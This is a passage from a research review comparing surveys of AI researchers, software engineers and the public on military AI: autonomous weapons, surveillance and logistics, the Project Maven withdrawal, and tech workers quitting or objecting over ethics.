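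RAND's survey suggests that most engineers don't object to the military as such, given how comfortable they were with AI in battlefield logistics or drone defense and how heavily they backed force in defense of NATO. RAND also points out that DOD's own ethical principles for AI show that the department is uncomfortable with some possible uses. An engineer who rejects AI killing without human supervision may therefore be closer to official policy than the word "divide" suggests.

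But Ryseff's remark is about what companies should do, while the scenarios were about what the military should do. Someone can accept that the army needs targeting software and still want their own employer to stay out of it, much as people accept the need for prisons without wanting to work for a company that runs them. The Google letter made a demand of Google, so engineers' comfort with a military use does not show that Google's staff would have voted the letter down.

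Saying that a divide is not "unbridgeable" is also a weak claim. It would be true of almost any disagreement short of total refusal, and a bridgeable divide can still cause a great deal of trouble. If a third of a company's engineers are uncomfortable with lethal uses, managers can probably work around them, unless those engineers include the few people who understand a particular system. CSET also notes that a few respondents were extremely concerned about every military application. The same share of employees at a company the size of Google could be hundreds of people, which is enough to organize a petition.

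The study also had no military sample. RAND's comparison group was contractor engineers, most of whom had never served. Measuring a civil-military divide directly would require asking officers and Pentagon officials about the same scenarios. In their companion report, Voss and Ryseff compared the Pentagon with Silicon Valley companies by analyzing the language of official documents. The two were furthest apart on sense of duty and also far apart on hierarchy. They were closest on what Voss and Ryseff call "clan" culture, and fairly close in their emphasis on innovation and flexibility. Such documents mostly describe the culture that leaders want, and tech workers may not share it, given their low trust in their leaders.

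RAND advised starting with cyberattacks, which engineers already see as a serious threat, and discussing with engineers in detail how the military would use AI. This advice fits the survey results, since respondents' comfort depended heavily on the details, but it fits less well with how companies now sell AI to the Pentagon. Google's 2026 agreement lets the military use its models for "any lawful purpose," which could include both the auditing that nearly all respondents accepted and some of the lethal uses that worried them, so an engineer who improves such a model can't choose which of these uses to support.

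The comparison groups have also changed. Ryseff chose his first group to represent companies that seldom took defense work. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the technology companies with defense contracts. A researcher who repeated the survey today would struggle to find large AI companies for the first group.

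## AI researchers' views on autonomous weapons, surveillance and military logistics

CSET and RAND surveyed people in the United States, most of them in industry. Zhang and colleagues had already asked about military AI in a survey of researchers, working in any country, who publish at the field's two leading conferences. They collected answers between September 16 and October 13, 2019, several months before CSET sent out its questionnaire. They asked directly about lethal autonomous weapons, which CSET did not.

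The survey was sent to 3,030 people who had either published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, or published there in 2015 and then answered an earlier survey about the future of AI. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. Of those invited, 524 completed at least part of the questionnaire, and about 438 answered the military questions. That estimate comes from adding the number of people who judged each of the three military uses, which gives 876, and dividing by two because each person judged two uses.

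About 54 percent of the respondents worked in North America, 33 percent in Europe and 12 percent in Asia, but 39 percent had earned their first degree in Asia. So when the survey asked about the military of the country where they did research, many were answering about a country they had moved to.

To check for response bias, the team looked up public information on 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. Respondents were more likely than these non-respondents to work in academia (80 percent versus 68) and to be studying for a doctorate (33 percent versus 20), and they had fewer citations. The team saw no "concerning levels" of response bias, but the check, like CSET's similar one, can't detect a difference in opinions. The Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's program for social science, provided part of the funding.

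### What researchers oppose

Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, selected at random and shown in random order. For each use, respondents said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on the technology.

The three uses were lethal autonomous weapons; surveillance technology to help intelligence agencies analyze images, video, sound and text; and logistics algorithms to help the military store, buy and transport "weapons and food."

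| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Average (−2 to 2) | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| People asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

The remaining respondents said they didn't know or gave no answer. Only two people strongly supported work on autonomous weapons. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 226 to 22, which is unusually lopsided for a survey question about AI.

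About 41 percent of researchers opposed surveillance work and 28 percent supported it, so the near-zero average mostly reflects disagreement rather than indifference. On logistics, the largest group was neutral, and supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one. Only 14 percent opposed the logistics work, although researchers were told plainly that the algorithms would help move weapons. Engineers in RAND's later survey responded in much the same way to battlefield supply chains.

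Because each person saw a random selection of uses, the difference in strong opposition between weapons (58 percent) and logistics (6 percent) must come from the descriptions, apart from a little random variation. The comparison with surveillance is harder to interpret because that question also changed the customer from the military to intelligence agencies.

The survey can't show which feature of the weapons respondents objected to. The questionnaire defined them as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. That definition covers a drone that hunts soldiers, but respondents could also have read it as covering a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. RAND's respondents were comfortable using force to intercept unmanned weapons, so some of Zhang's 58 percent might have accepted a purely defensive system. A follow-up question about the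 target would have settled this.

The survey also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 problems over the next ten years. Researchers rated developing treaties to prevent the misuse of autonomous weapons at 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 3, in the middle of the list and slightly below data privacy and the safety of self-driving cars. It was not a standout priority, despite researchers' strong opposition to building the weapons. The wording may have lowered the rating, because a treaty against "misuse" implies that some uses are acceptable, which may not have appealed to people who want a complete ban.

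### Support for Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The team also asked 453 respondents whether they supported Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract. Of these, 38 percent strongly supported the decision, 21 percent somewhat supported it, 23 percent were neutral, and 9 percent opposed it.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, but only 41 percent opposed researchers working on surveillance, even though Maven's software analyzed drone video and the survey described surveillance technology as a way to analyze images and video, among other things. Some respondents must therefore have supported the withdrawal without opposing surveillance work in general.

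They could have had several reasons. Maven served military operations, which people may like less than intelligence gathering. Respondents also read in the question that some Google employees had "voiced ethical concerns," but saw no argument for the contract, which probably raised support for the withdrawal. Some may simply have felt that a company should listen to its staff. The questionnaire invited respondents to explain their answers, but Zhang and colleagues do not report those explanations.

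Each one-point increase in support for weapons research was associated with an average drop of 0.47 points in support for Google's decision on Maven, or 0.44 points after controlling for gender, place of study, place of work and type of employer. Respondents may have seen Maven as a step toward autonomous weapons, as some of its critics did, or a general distrust of the military may explain both answers.

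The result also qualifies Ryseff's later remark that tech experts don't oppose their companies being involved in "the business of war," since a clear majority of these researchers approved when Google withdrew from some of that business. However, few of them worked at Google, and approving of a decision that another organization has already made requires no sacrifice.

### What opponents said they would do

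People who opposed a use were then asked what they would do if their own organization had decided to research that technology. They could choose more than one action from a list.

| Action | Weapons: opponents | Weapons: all asked | Surveillance: all asked | Logistics: all asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 29% | 9% |
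| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 13% | 4% |

The two columns for weapons count the same people but use different denominators. Of the 225 opponents, 42 percent, or roughly 94 people, said they would resign or threaten to. That is 31 percent of the 306 researchers asked about weapons. The 31 percent is often quoted as a share of all 524 researchers surveyed, but 218 of them were not asked about weapons.

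The article reports that 75 percent of opponents would avoid the work and that 42 percent of "those respondents" would resign or threaten to. The 42 percent is a share of all opponents, not only of those who would avoid the work. Otherwise, about 23 percent of all respondents would resign or threaten to, but the article's tables give 31 percent.

The overall figures also assume that only opponents would act. This is mostly reasonable, but someone could be neutral about weapons research in their country and still object when their own laboratory takes it up. The 31 percent may therefore be slightly lower than it would have been if all respondents had been asked.

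Less than 1 percent of the researchers who opposed autonomous weapons said they would do nothing, compared with 3.5 percent of opponents for surveillance and 7.5 percent for military logistics. Zhang and colleagues' May 2021 preprint rounds the last two figures to 4 and 8 percent, but its other military figures are the same.

Opponents of each use were about equally likely to say they would avoid the project (73 to 75 percent), but 42 percent of opponents of weapons work said they would resign or threaten to, compared with 27 percent for surveillance and 18 percent for logistics. Strength of opposition could explain most of this difference. The number who would resign or threaten to was about half the number of strong opponents for both weapons (94 and 178) and surveillance (31 and 58), and somewhat less than half for logistics (7 and 17). Researchers who strongly object may be about as likely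 to threaten to leave whatever the technology is, with weapons producing many more strong objections. The article does not break down the actions by strength of opposition, which would be needed to confirm this.

The most useful figure for employers may be the 55 percent who would avoid working on weapons, since it is the largest and avoiding the work takes little courage. The 31 percent who would resign or threaten to resign is harder to interpret, because some of them would only threaten to, possibly as a bargaining move. A third of the respondents were also doctoral students, for whom "resign from your job" could mean giving up a degree or could mean very little.

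### Why these answers look harsher than CSET's

Nearly a third of Zhang's respondents said they would resign, or threaten to resign, over autonomous weapons. Very few of CSET's respondents said the same about any of the contracts they read, including the battlefield ones. Both groups objected most to the same uses, and the biggest difference between the surveys is probably that only Zhang's covered building autonomous weapons.

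The best evidence that objections depend on the type of military work comes from the 2019 survey. When the same population answered the same question about logistics, the share who would resign or threaten to resign fell to 2 percent, close to what Aiken and colleagues found. They had asked about a headset contract, which gave respondents much less to object to than an autonomous weapon would have. In RAND's survey, 71 percent of American engineers were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, similar to the 74 percent of Zhang's researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons. The questions were too different for the similar percentages to mean much, but RAND's result suggests that industry engineers are also uneasy about such weapons.

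The two surveys also sampled different people. CSET surveyed industry staff, most of them American, while Zhang's respondents were mostly academics, nearly half of them outside North America, and had little trust in the military of the country where they worked. Working in academia doesn't seem to explain the gap on its own, because academics and industry researchers in Zhang's sample gave almost identical average answers on weapons. Still, an industry researcher who publishes at NeurIPS may have more in common with a professor than with an engineer who maintains a cloud product.

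The difference in the main questions should have made Zhang's respondents look less opposed, because many people who would never build a weapon themselves accept that others in their country will. The result on weapons is therefore stronger, since 74 percent opposed even other people's work.

The questions about action have the opposite effect. Zhang's respondents saw the list of actions right after declaring their opposition, and every option except "nothing" and a blank for other answers was a way to resist. Having just said they strongly opposed a project, they may have felt they ought to pick something. CSET's list, which all respondents saw, included ways to support the bid. CSET's respondents were also reacting to a bid their employer was still considering, while Zhang's were reacting to a decision already made. At that point, raising concerns may seem pointless and leaving may seem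 like the only option.

Timing could also have mattered. Threatening to resign was probably easier to imagine in autumn 2019 than in spring 2020, when CSET's respondents were in the first months of the pandemic.

### Evidence since 2019

The next large survey of AI researchers to touch on the military dealt with money. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question asked how government funding for AI should change in different areas. Researchers clearly favored health care and education and showed "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI," according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

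This finding is compatible with the 2019 results but can't update them. A question about funding measures priorities, and a researcher who thinks armies already have plenty of money might want no increase without objecting to military AI. "Military AI" also covers everything from payroll software to autonomous drones, and the 2019 answers show that researchers' views depend heavily on the application. A researcher who wanted more money for logistics but none for weapons could not have said so.

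The military was a minor subject in the London survey. The team's first report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists 13 main findings, none about military AI. O'Donovan and colleagues had no category for weapons when they sorted researchers' written answers about their greatest worry. The closest category was geopolitics, which covered worries that AI would drive international competition or conflict and contained only 0.2 percent of the answers. The team put one answer that named "armed forces" among those likely to misuse AI under malicious use, along with answers about criminals.

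No survey since 2019 appears to have asked AI researchers specifically about autonomous weapons. Newer work has surveyed the general public instead. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, describe military AI, from attack drones to software that helps select targets, as an established part of modern conflict, though it was still a future possibility for most of Zhang's respondents.

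Researchers' opinions could have moved in either direction since then. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have persuaded some, especially in Europe, that their own armies need such weapons, while the use of AI to select targets in real wars may have made others more opposed to them. The field has also grown so much that many of today's conference authors were students in 2019 or had not yet started their degrees.

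## How researchers' views of military AI compare with the public's

AI researchers in the United States trust the US military with AI much less than the American public does. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests if those organizations had strong influence over it. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust), researchers based in the US gave the US military an average of 0.73. The public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 US adults, making it one of the institutions Americans trusted most.

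The order reverses for the United Nations, which researchers scored at 1.74 and the public at 1.06. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1.74 includes researchers in every country, so some of the gap may reflect differences between Americans and people elsewhere rather than between researchers and the public.

The military figure has a different weakness, which is that only 56 US-based researchers rated the US military, because Zhang's team showed each person only five organizations. The gap of 0.83 points is still too large to be due to chance. Even if those 56 ratings were as scattered as an average of 0.73 allows, the margin of error would be about 0.34 points. The wording also differed slightly. YouGov asked about "confidence" in organizations to develop or manage AI, but that difference seems unlikely to double a score. Nationality may explain more of the gap, because many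 researchers in the US grew up elsewhere and have no particular reason to feel attached to its armed forces.

Aiken and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI professionals, using 75 responses to their own survey and the same 2018 survey of the public. The professionals also trusted the US military less than the public did, though they trusted the US government slightly more. The public trusted university researchers most, with the military a close second. The professionals trusted academia and their own employers most, and trusted the European Union and other intergovernmental bodies more than the US military. Both comparisons rely on the same survey of the public, so any flaw in it would distort both.

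Aiken's team asked 67 of the professionals how they felt about particular agencies. Majorities rated the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, favorably, while the Department of Homeland Security received the lowest ratings. The professionals' doubts seem to be more about what the military would do with AI than about the military in general.

### What Americans think of AI weapons

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 US adults online in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48 percent opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 39 percent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent against. Strong support roughly doubled,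 to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup describes the question as being about other nations in general.

The share with no opinion hardly changed (13 percent, then 15), so the net movement was from opposition to support. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a similar shift in an earlier poll, from 2018, where support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were developing similar weapons.

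In the Gallup survey, 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. But competing with other countries is not their top priority for government policy on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control very or extremely important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

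The public's answers also depend on which options a pollster offers. On February 25, 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The Pentagon was then threatening to penalize Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 21 percent wanted the US to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49 percent supported researching them but not deploying them, and 13 percent opposed even research.

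Gallup's reported results include no such middle position, so its 39 percent may include people who want the weapons as a precaution but hope the military never uses them. In the Morning Consult poll, 71 percent agreed that the US should research and develop AI weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. That statement includes reasons to agree but none to disagree, which probably raised the figure.

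Morning Consult also found that 53 percent of the public thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29 percent thought they should have to give the military full access. A similar share of the researchers in Zhang's survey, 59 percent, supported Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. However, 56 percent of the public had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, which means many respondents were giving a first reaction.

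In a telephone poll the following month, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults, reached by random dialing, about something closer to current military practice. Fifty-one percent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it. Respondents split almost evenly on using AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45 percent in favor and 44 percent against. A similar share of AI researchers (41 percent) had opposed surveillance work in 2019, but fewer had supported it and many more had taken neither side.

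### Six scenarios in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) presents the broadest recent survey. The survey was part of a larger study by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people for that study in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 to 7.

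| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identify potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Suggest attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

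In every country, people found the non-lethal uses more appropriate than the lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system least appropriate. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was widest in the European countries and smaller in China and Taiwan. Differences between countries were otherwise modest, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in people's overall support.

Average ratings were favorable except for the autonomous lethal system in the United Kingdom, which fell below the midpoint at 3.89. (Jungherr's team give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) These ratings look surprisingly permissive beside the American polls. One probable reason is the scenario's wording, which described a "defense system" on a battlefield. Jungherr's team expect more principled opposition to an offensive weapon.

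The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on the scale for that belief went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Hawkish views on military force came second, at 0.17. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with support for the six uses taken together, but it predicted opposition to the autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they thought their country couldn't do without such a powerful technology.

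AI researchers don't fit this pattern well. Most of them presumably think AI is useful, since they have made a career of it, yet most of those in Zhang's survey opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Their distrust of the military or their knowledge of how AI systems fail could explain this, but neither survey tested either explanation.

### Why polls find opposition and experiments find conditions

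Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them without describing a situation. In late 2018, Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 61 percent opposed it while 22 percent supported it (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of*). Experiments in the United States have found that support depends on the context. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* raises the question of whether people have a deep moral objection or a more flexible opinion.

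Polls measure the level of support for autonomous weapons but leave respondents to imagine the weapon, the enemy and the danger, while experiments measure how much such details change people's answers. A majority can therefore oppose autonomous weapons when the question gives no details, even if many of the same people would accept one in a particular situation.

The details in an experiment can also raise support overall. Many earlier experiments described attacks on terrorists, whom few people want to protect, and most used only American respondents. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether these choices mattered by running an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what they told respondents about targeting risks, such as the danger of misidentifying a target.

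Information about risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but the type of enemy made no significant difference. This suggests that the use of terrorist targets in the earlier experiments had not inflated support by much. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

The result for the type of enemy doesn't necessarily conflict with Gallup's finding about rivals. Rosendorf's team varied who the enemy was, while Gallup asked about a world in which other countries already have the weapons. People may care a great deal about being outgunned even if it matters little to them whether the target is a militia or an army.

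Gallup's result is also weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because Gallup apparently asked the same people both questions. They could see what had changed between the two and may have felt prompted to reconsider their answers. Giving each version to a random half of the sample would have avoided this.

### Would researchers soften too?

Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers Gallup's second question. The closest evidence is CSET's finding that a growing foreign threat would make 40 percent of those who felt positive about Pentagon work more willing to do it, but only 9 percent of those who felt negative about it.

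In Gallup's poll, by contrast, opposition fell by a third, from 48 to 32 percent. Because CSET's negative group had only 33 people, the true share there could be as high as about 24 percent. Even if everyone in that share changed sides, opposition would fall by a smaller proportion than it did in Gallup's poll.

The questions differ too much to establish how researchers' views compare with the public's. CSET asked people about their own work rather than national policy. It also asked about threats in general rather than rivals' AI weapons, which are a more direct reason for a country to build its own.

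Zhang and colleagues found another hint that arguments about rivals carry less weight with researchers than with the public. They asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of US-China competition over AI. Researchers rated it 1.77 out of 3, the lowest of 13 issues, while the US public rated it 2.52. Researchers with a first degree from China rated it 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with a US degree and 1.59 for those with a European one. Zhang's team warn that the question's wording may explain the low rating, because researchers might take the danger seriously but doubt that careful management would help. Someone who wanted America to win might also have given a low rating.

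Researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons was also unusually firm, with 58 percent strongly opposed. Even if every researcher who was neutral or only somewhat opposed had supported the weapons, support would have reached only about 38 percent, well below the 53 percent in Gallup's rival scenario.

Researchers would probably soften their opposition to military AI less than the public would. RAND's survey of software engineers supports this. Although most respondents already saw China and Russia as serious threats, most were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force.

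### The same unease, but less trust

AI workers and the public are closest on whether a machine should kill without supervision. In ITIF's February 2026 poll, 79 percent of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco 2026) reports a similar 75 percent from a March Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president wants such limits, paid for that poll, but its result is close to ITIF's.

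Public opinion is less settled than these figures suggest. When Ipsos asked Americans directly about autonomous weapons in 2018, 52 percent were opposed, 24 percent were in favor and the rest took neither side. Opposition was much more widespread among researchers surveyed a year later, with 74 percent opposing work on these weapons and about 8 percent supporting it.

The evidence is less clear on whether researchers and the public still differ as much in their trust of the military. In ITIF's poll, only 14 percent of Americans named the military as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, the same share as named AI companies. Another 22 percent named an independent scientific or ethics board, and 25 percent weren't sure. These results don't show that trust in the military has fallen sharply since 2018, because respondents could name only their first choice, and someone who trusts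 the military a fair amount may trust an ethics board more.

Age probably explains part of the gap. In Quinnipiac University's poll, adults born from 1997 onward opposed AI target selection by 69 percent to 24, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47 to 32. Most of the AI workers in CSET's survey were between 25 and 44, and only 11 percent were over 55. Comparing them with other Americans their age might shrink the gap considerably.

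Young people's opposition may have more to do with the military than with a special distrust of machines, as seems to be the case for many AI workers. YouGov (2026) polled 1,559 US citizens in July and found that 22 percent of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, twice the share among all adults. If AI workers do object mainly to the military, their agreement with the public on human control would matter less in practice. Both groups want a person to decide when to kill, but in a war that person is usually a soldier, and AI workers have less confidence in the military than the public does.

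## Surveys of tech workers on harmful work and quitting over ethics

Some surveys ask tech workers whether they have seen their company do something they thought harmful, and what they did about it. The answers describe *recalled behavior*, or what people say they did, whereas most of the questions about military projects so far concerned work that respondents might do one day. Few of these surveys ask specifically about military work, and most cover tech workers in general rather than AI professionals. But they come closer than any attitude survey to counting the people who have left a job over ethics.

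### How many saw harmful decisions, and how many left

The best-known figures come from *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a report for Doteveryone, a British think tank that promoted responsible technology. The pollster Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK tech workers online between February 25 and March 6, 2019. It used the government's list of digital, data and technology roles, so the sample included designers and product managers as well as programmers, in all parts of the economy.

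Ipsos MORI asked respondents whether they had experienced a situation at work where they thought decisions about a technology's design, creation or marketing could have negative consequences for people or society. Twenty-eight percent, or 287 people, said yes. Ipsos MORI then asked only those 287 what they had done, and they could give more than one answer. Fifty-one percent had raised the matter with colleagues and 47 percent with a manager or human resources. Twenty-nine percent had reported it to an external body, 18 percent (53 people) had left the company as a result, and 10 percent had done nothing.

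Of all tech workers, 5 percent had left a company over such a decision. The 18 percent is a share of only some tech workers, and the higher figures for AI workers and senior managers are likewise shares of only some people in those groups.

| | All tech workers | AI workers | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a decision they thought harmful | 28% | 59% | 47% |
| Left, as a share of those who saw one | 18% | 27% | 26% |
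| Left, as a share of the whole group | 5% | 16% | 12% |

Miller and Coldicutt do not say how many AI workers the one-in-six figure is based on. Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a company, so the AI group can't have had more than about 340 members, and it was probably much smaller. If it had 100, the 16 percent would be 16 people, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The question was also very broad. Respondents mentioned addictive features, job losses from automation, weak security and products sold without proper testing. An engineer who left over a buggy product counts the same as one who left over surveillance. None of the published examples concerns weapons, so the survey can't show how many people have quit over military work.

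The question also set no time limit, so the 5 percent covers whole careers, and the share who leave over ethics in any one year must be smaller. Senior managers have had longer careers in which to see bad decisions, and they are more often present when someone makes one. Either could explain why they reported so many.

Miller and Coldicutt also report that 79 percent of those who raised concerns, and 93 percent of those in AI, had them resolved satisfactorily. This is hard to reconcile with the 27 percent of concerned AI workers who left, since unresolved complaints could explain the departure of at most 7 percent of those who complained. The other leavers must have quit without complaining first or quit even though their complaint had been resolved. Or they could have had one concern resolved and quit over another, since the question about actions referred to "the occasion(s)".

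A later British survey asked only about the past year. BCS, the professional body for information technology, surveyed its UK members in August 2023, and 1,304 answered. In BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, 19 percent said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in that time, and another 12 percent weren't sure. If a fifth of tech workers faced a new problem every year, far more than 28 percent would face one over a career, so either the same people face problems repeatedly or "ethical challenge" covers more than harmful products. For example, a member might have counted doubts about using a foreign supplier. One respondent quoted in BCS's *Ethical dilemmas report* had declined to advise a foreign military organization.

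BCS also asked how employers had helped. Forty-one percent of those who answered had received no support, and 13 percent of that group had been threatened with dismissal, had faced disciplinary action or had left. That is about 5 percent of everyone who answered the question. The figure combines people who left with people who were threatened or disciplined, so it isn't a quitting rate.

### What developers say they would do

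The largest survey to ask developers about ethics asked what they would do, not what they had done. More than 100,000 people took the programming site Stack Overflow's annual survey in January 2018, two months before the public learned of Google's part in Project Maven. Stack Overflow's *2018 Developer Survey Results Live* (2018) concluded that very few developers would write unethical code, but that beyond this they saw "a lot of ethical gray." According to Packt Hub, 58.5 percent said they would refuse to write unethical code, 4.8 percent said they would write it, and more than a third said it depended on what it was.

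Stack Overflow let respondents decide what "unethical" meant, so anyone who answered yes was admitting they would do something they thought was wrong. The tiny share of yes answers is therefore unsurprising. Those who said "it depends" may have been more candid, or may have wanted a specific example before answering.

Fudzilla's *Developers leave moral choices to management* reported that 58 percent of developers held upper management responsible for unethical code, while 23 percent named the person who had the idea and 20 percent the developer who wrote the code. About 80 percent also thought developers had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code, and 13 percent said they would report unethical code publicly, according to HackerNoon's *The biggest takeaways from StackOverflow's Developer Survey 2018*.

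A newer survey that described a specific request got a very different result. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area, whom the research firm RIWI surveyed by smartphone in mid-2024. The developers were asked what they would do if pressured to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties," for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

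58.5 percent of developers would refuse to write unethical code, but at most 26 percent would refuse to build a surveillance tool. Wording probably explains much of the difference. Miklian and Hoelscher did not call the feature unethical, and a security tool that could be used on citizens may also have a good purpose. Their question also put respondents under pressure, as a real employer might. The samples also differ, since Stack Overflow's respondents came from around the world.

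IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) overstated the result when it said engineers had confessed that they would "turn a blind eye." The 74 percent had not confessed to anything they had done, and some might have built the feature only after objecting. Miklian and Hoelscher call the results exploratory and say that the sample was not random.

Over half of respondents to the same survey had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The question covered only current employers, so the figure excludes any project that made someone leave an earlier one.

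Reminding developers of their profession's rules does not seem to change what they say they would do. NC State (2018) described an experiment in which 105 experienced US developers and 63 graduate students read 11 scenarios, most based on real Stack Overflow questions. Half first saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and the others were only told that ethics was important. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Similarly, when CSET showed AI professionals the Pentagon's ethical principles, more than half said the principles changed nothing.

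### Why people who object stay

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) combined a survey with interviews in *It's about power* to learn what happens after a developer objects. Between May and August 2022 they collected 115 responses from people who had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them for about 40 minutes each. They recruited on Twitter, on message boards, through Stack Overflow's blog and in channels devoted to software ethics. The respondents volunteered because they had something to tell, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the study can't show how common any concern is.

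The researchers did not define ethics, so respondents raised whatever had troubled them. Military use came up most often, in 17 responses, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five of the 17 had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Others had built combat training simulations or logistics systems. Most of those with military concerns feared that their work would injure or kill someone, though one asked whether they were "indirectly contributing to the ills of imperialism."

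Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question:

- **A bug.** One engineer reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in serious accidents, so the company investigated at once and found a data entry mistake.
- **A feature.** A consultant had to round down the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.
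- **A product.** A contractor had to build a model that found people likely to take on unsustainable debt, so that a lender could profit from them.
- **The whole organization.** An employee of a payday lender saw no point in complaining, since the only remedy was for the founders to close the company.

Concerns about military work often fall into the last group. An engineer at a weapons company who objects to weapons can't resolve that concern by reporting a defect, because weapons are what the company makes. At a large technology company the objection may be narrower, because the company could drop one contract and stay in business, as Google did with Maven.

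Money was one of the main reasons people gave for not acting. Respondents mentioned families, medical conditions and high prices. Savings or parents who could help made it easier to resist. One interviewee could afford to leave because of a life insurance payment after their father's death. Immigrants on the US H-1B work visa would have to leave the country if they lost their job and didn't find a new one quickly. An aid worker who raised concerns was told that their career in that small field was more or less over.

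Others lacked the authority to change anything. One interviewee suspected that the telecoms product he was improving helped the National Security Agency track people, but it was already in use and he had been hired only for minor upgrades. Moving to a different project was easier for senior staff at companies with plenty of other work. Hostile managers discouraged complaints, but some people also hesitated to complain to friendly managers because they didn't want to accuse them of doing harm.

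People also resisted in ways an employer would hardly notice. Some did deliberately poor work, and one pretended to finish a task. Others turned down job offers or never applied, which many saw as easier than resigning. Because this last group never joined the company, a survey of a defense contractor's staff would not include them, and neither would Doteveryone's count of 53 people who had left.

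Refusing or leaving a project did not always stop it. One respondent turned down a contract and saw the company hire someone else. But a consultant heard that his client had canceled the project after he left, and another respondent doubted that the remaining team had the skills to finish.

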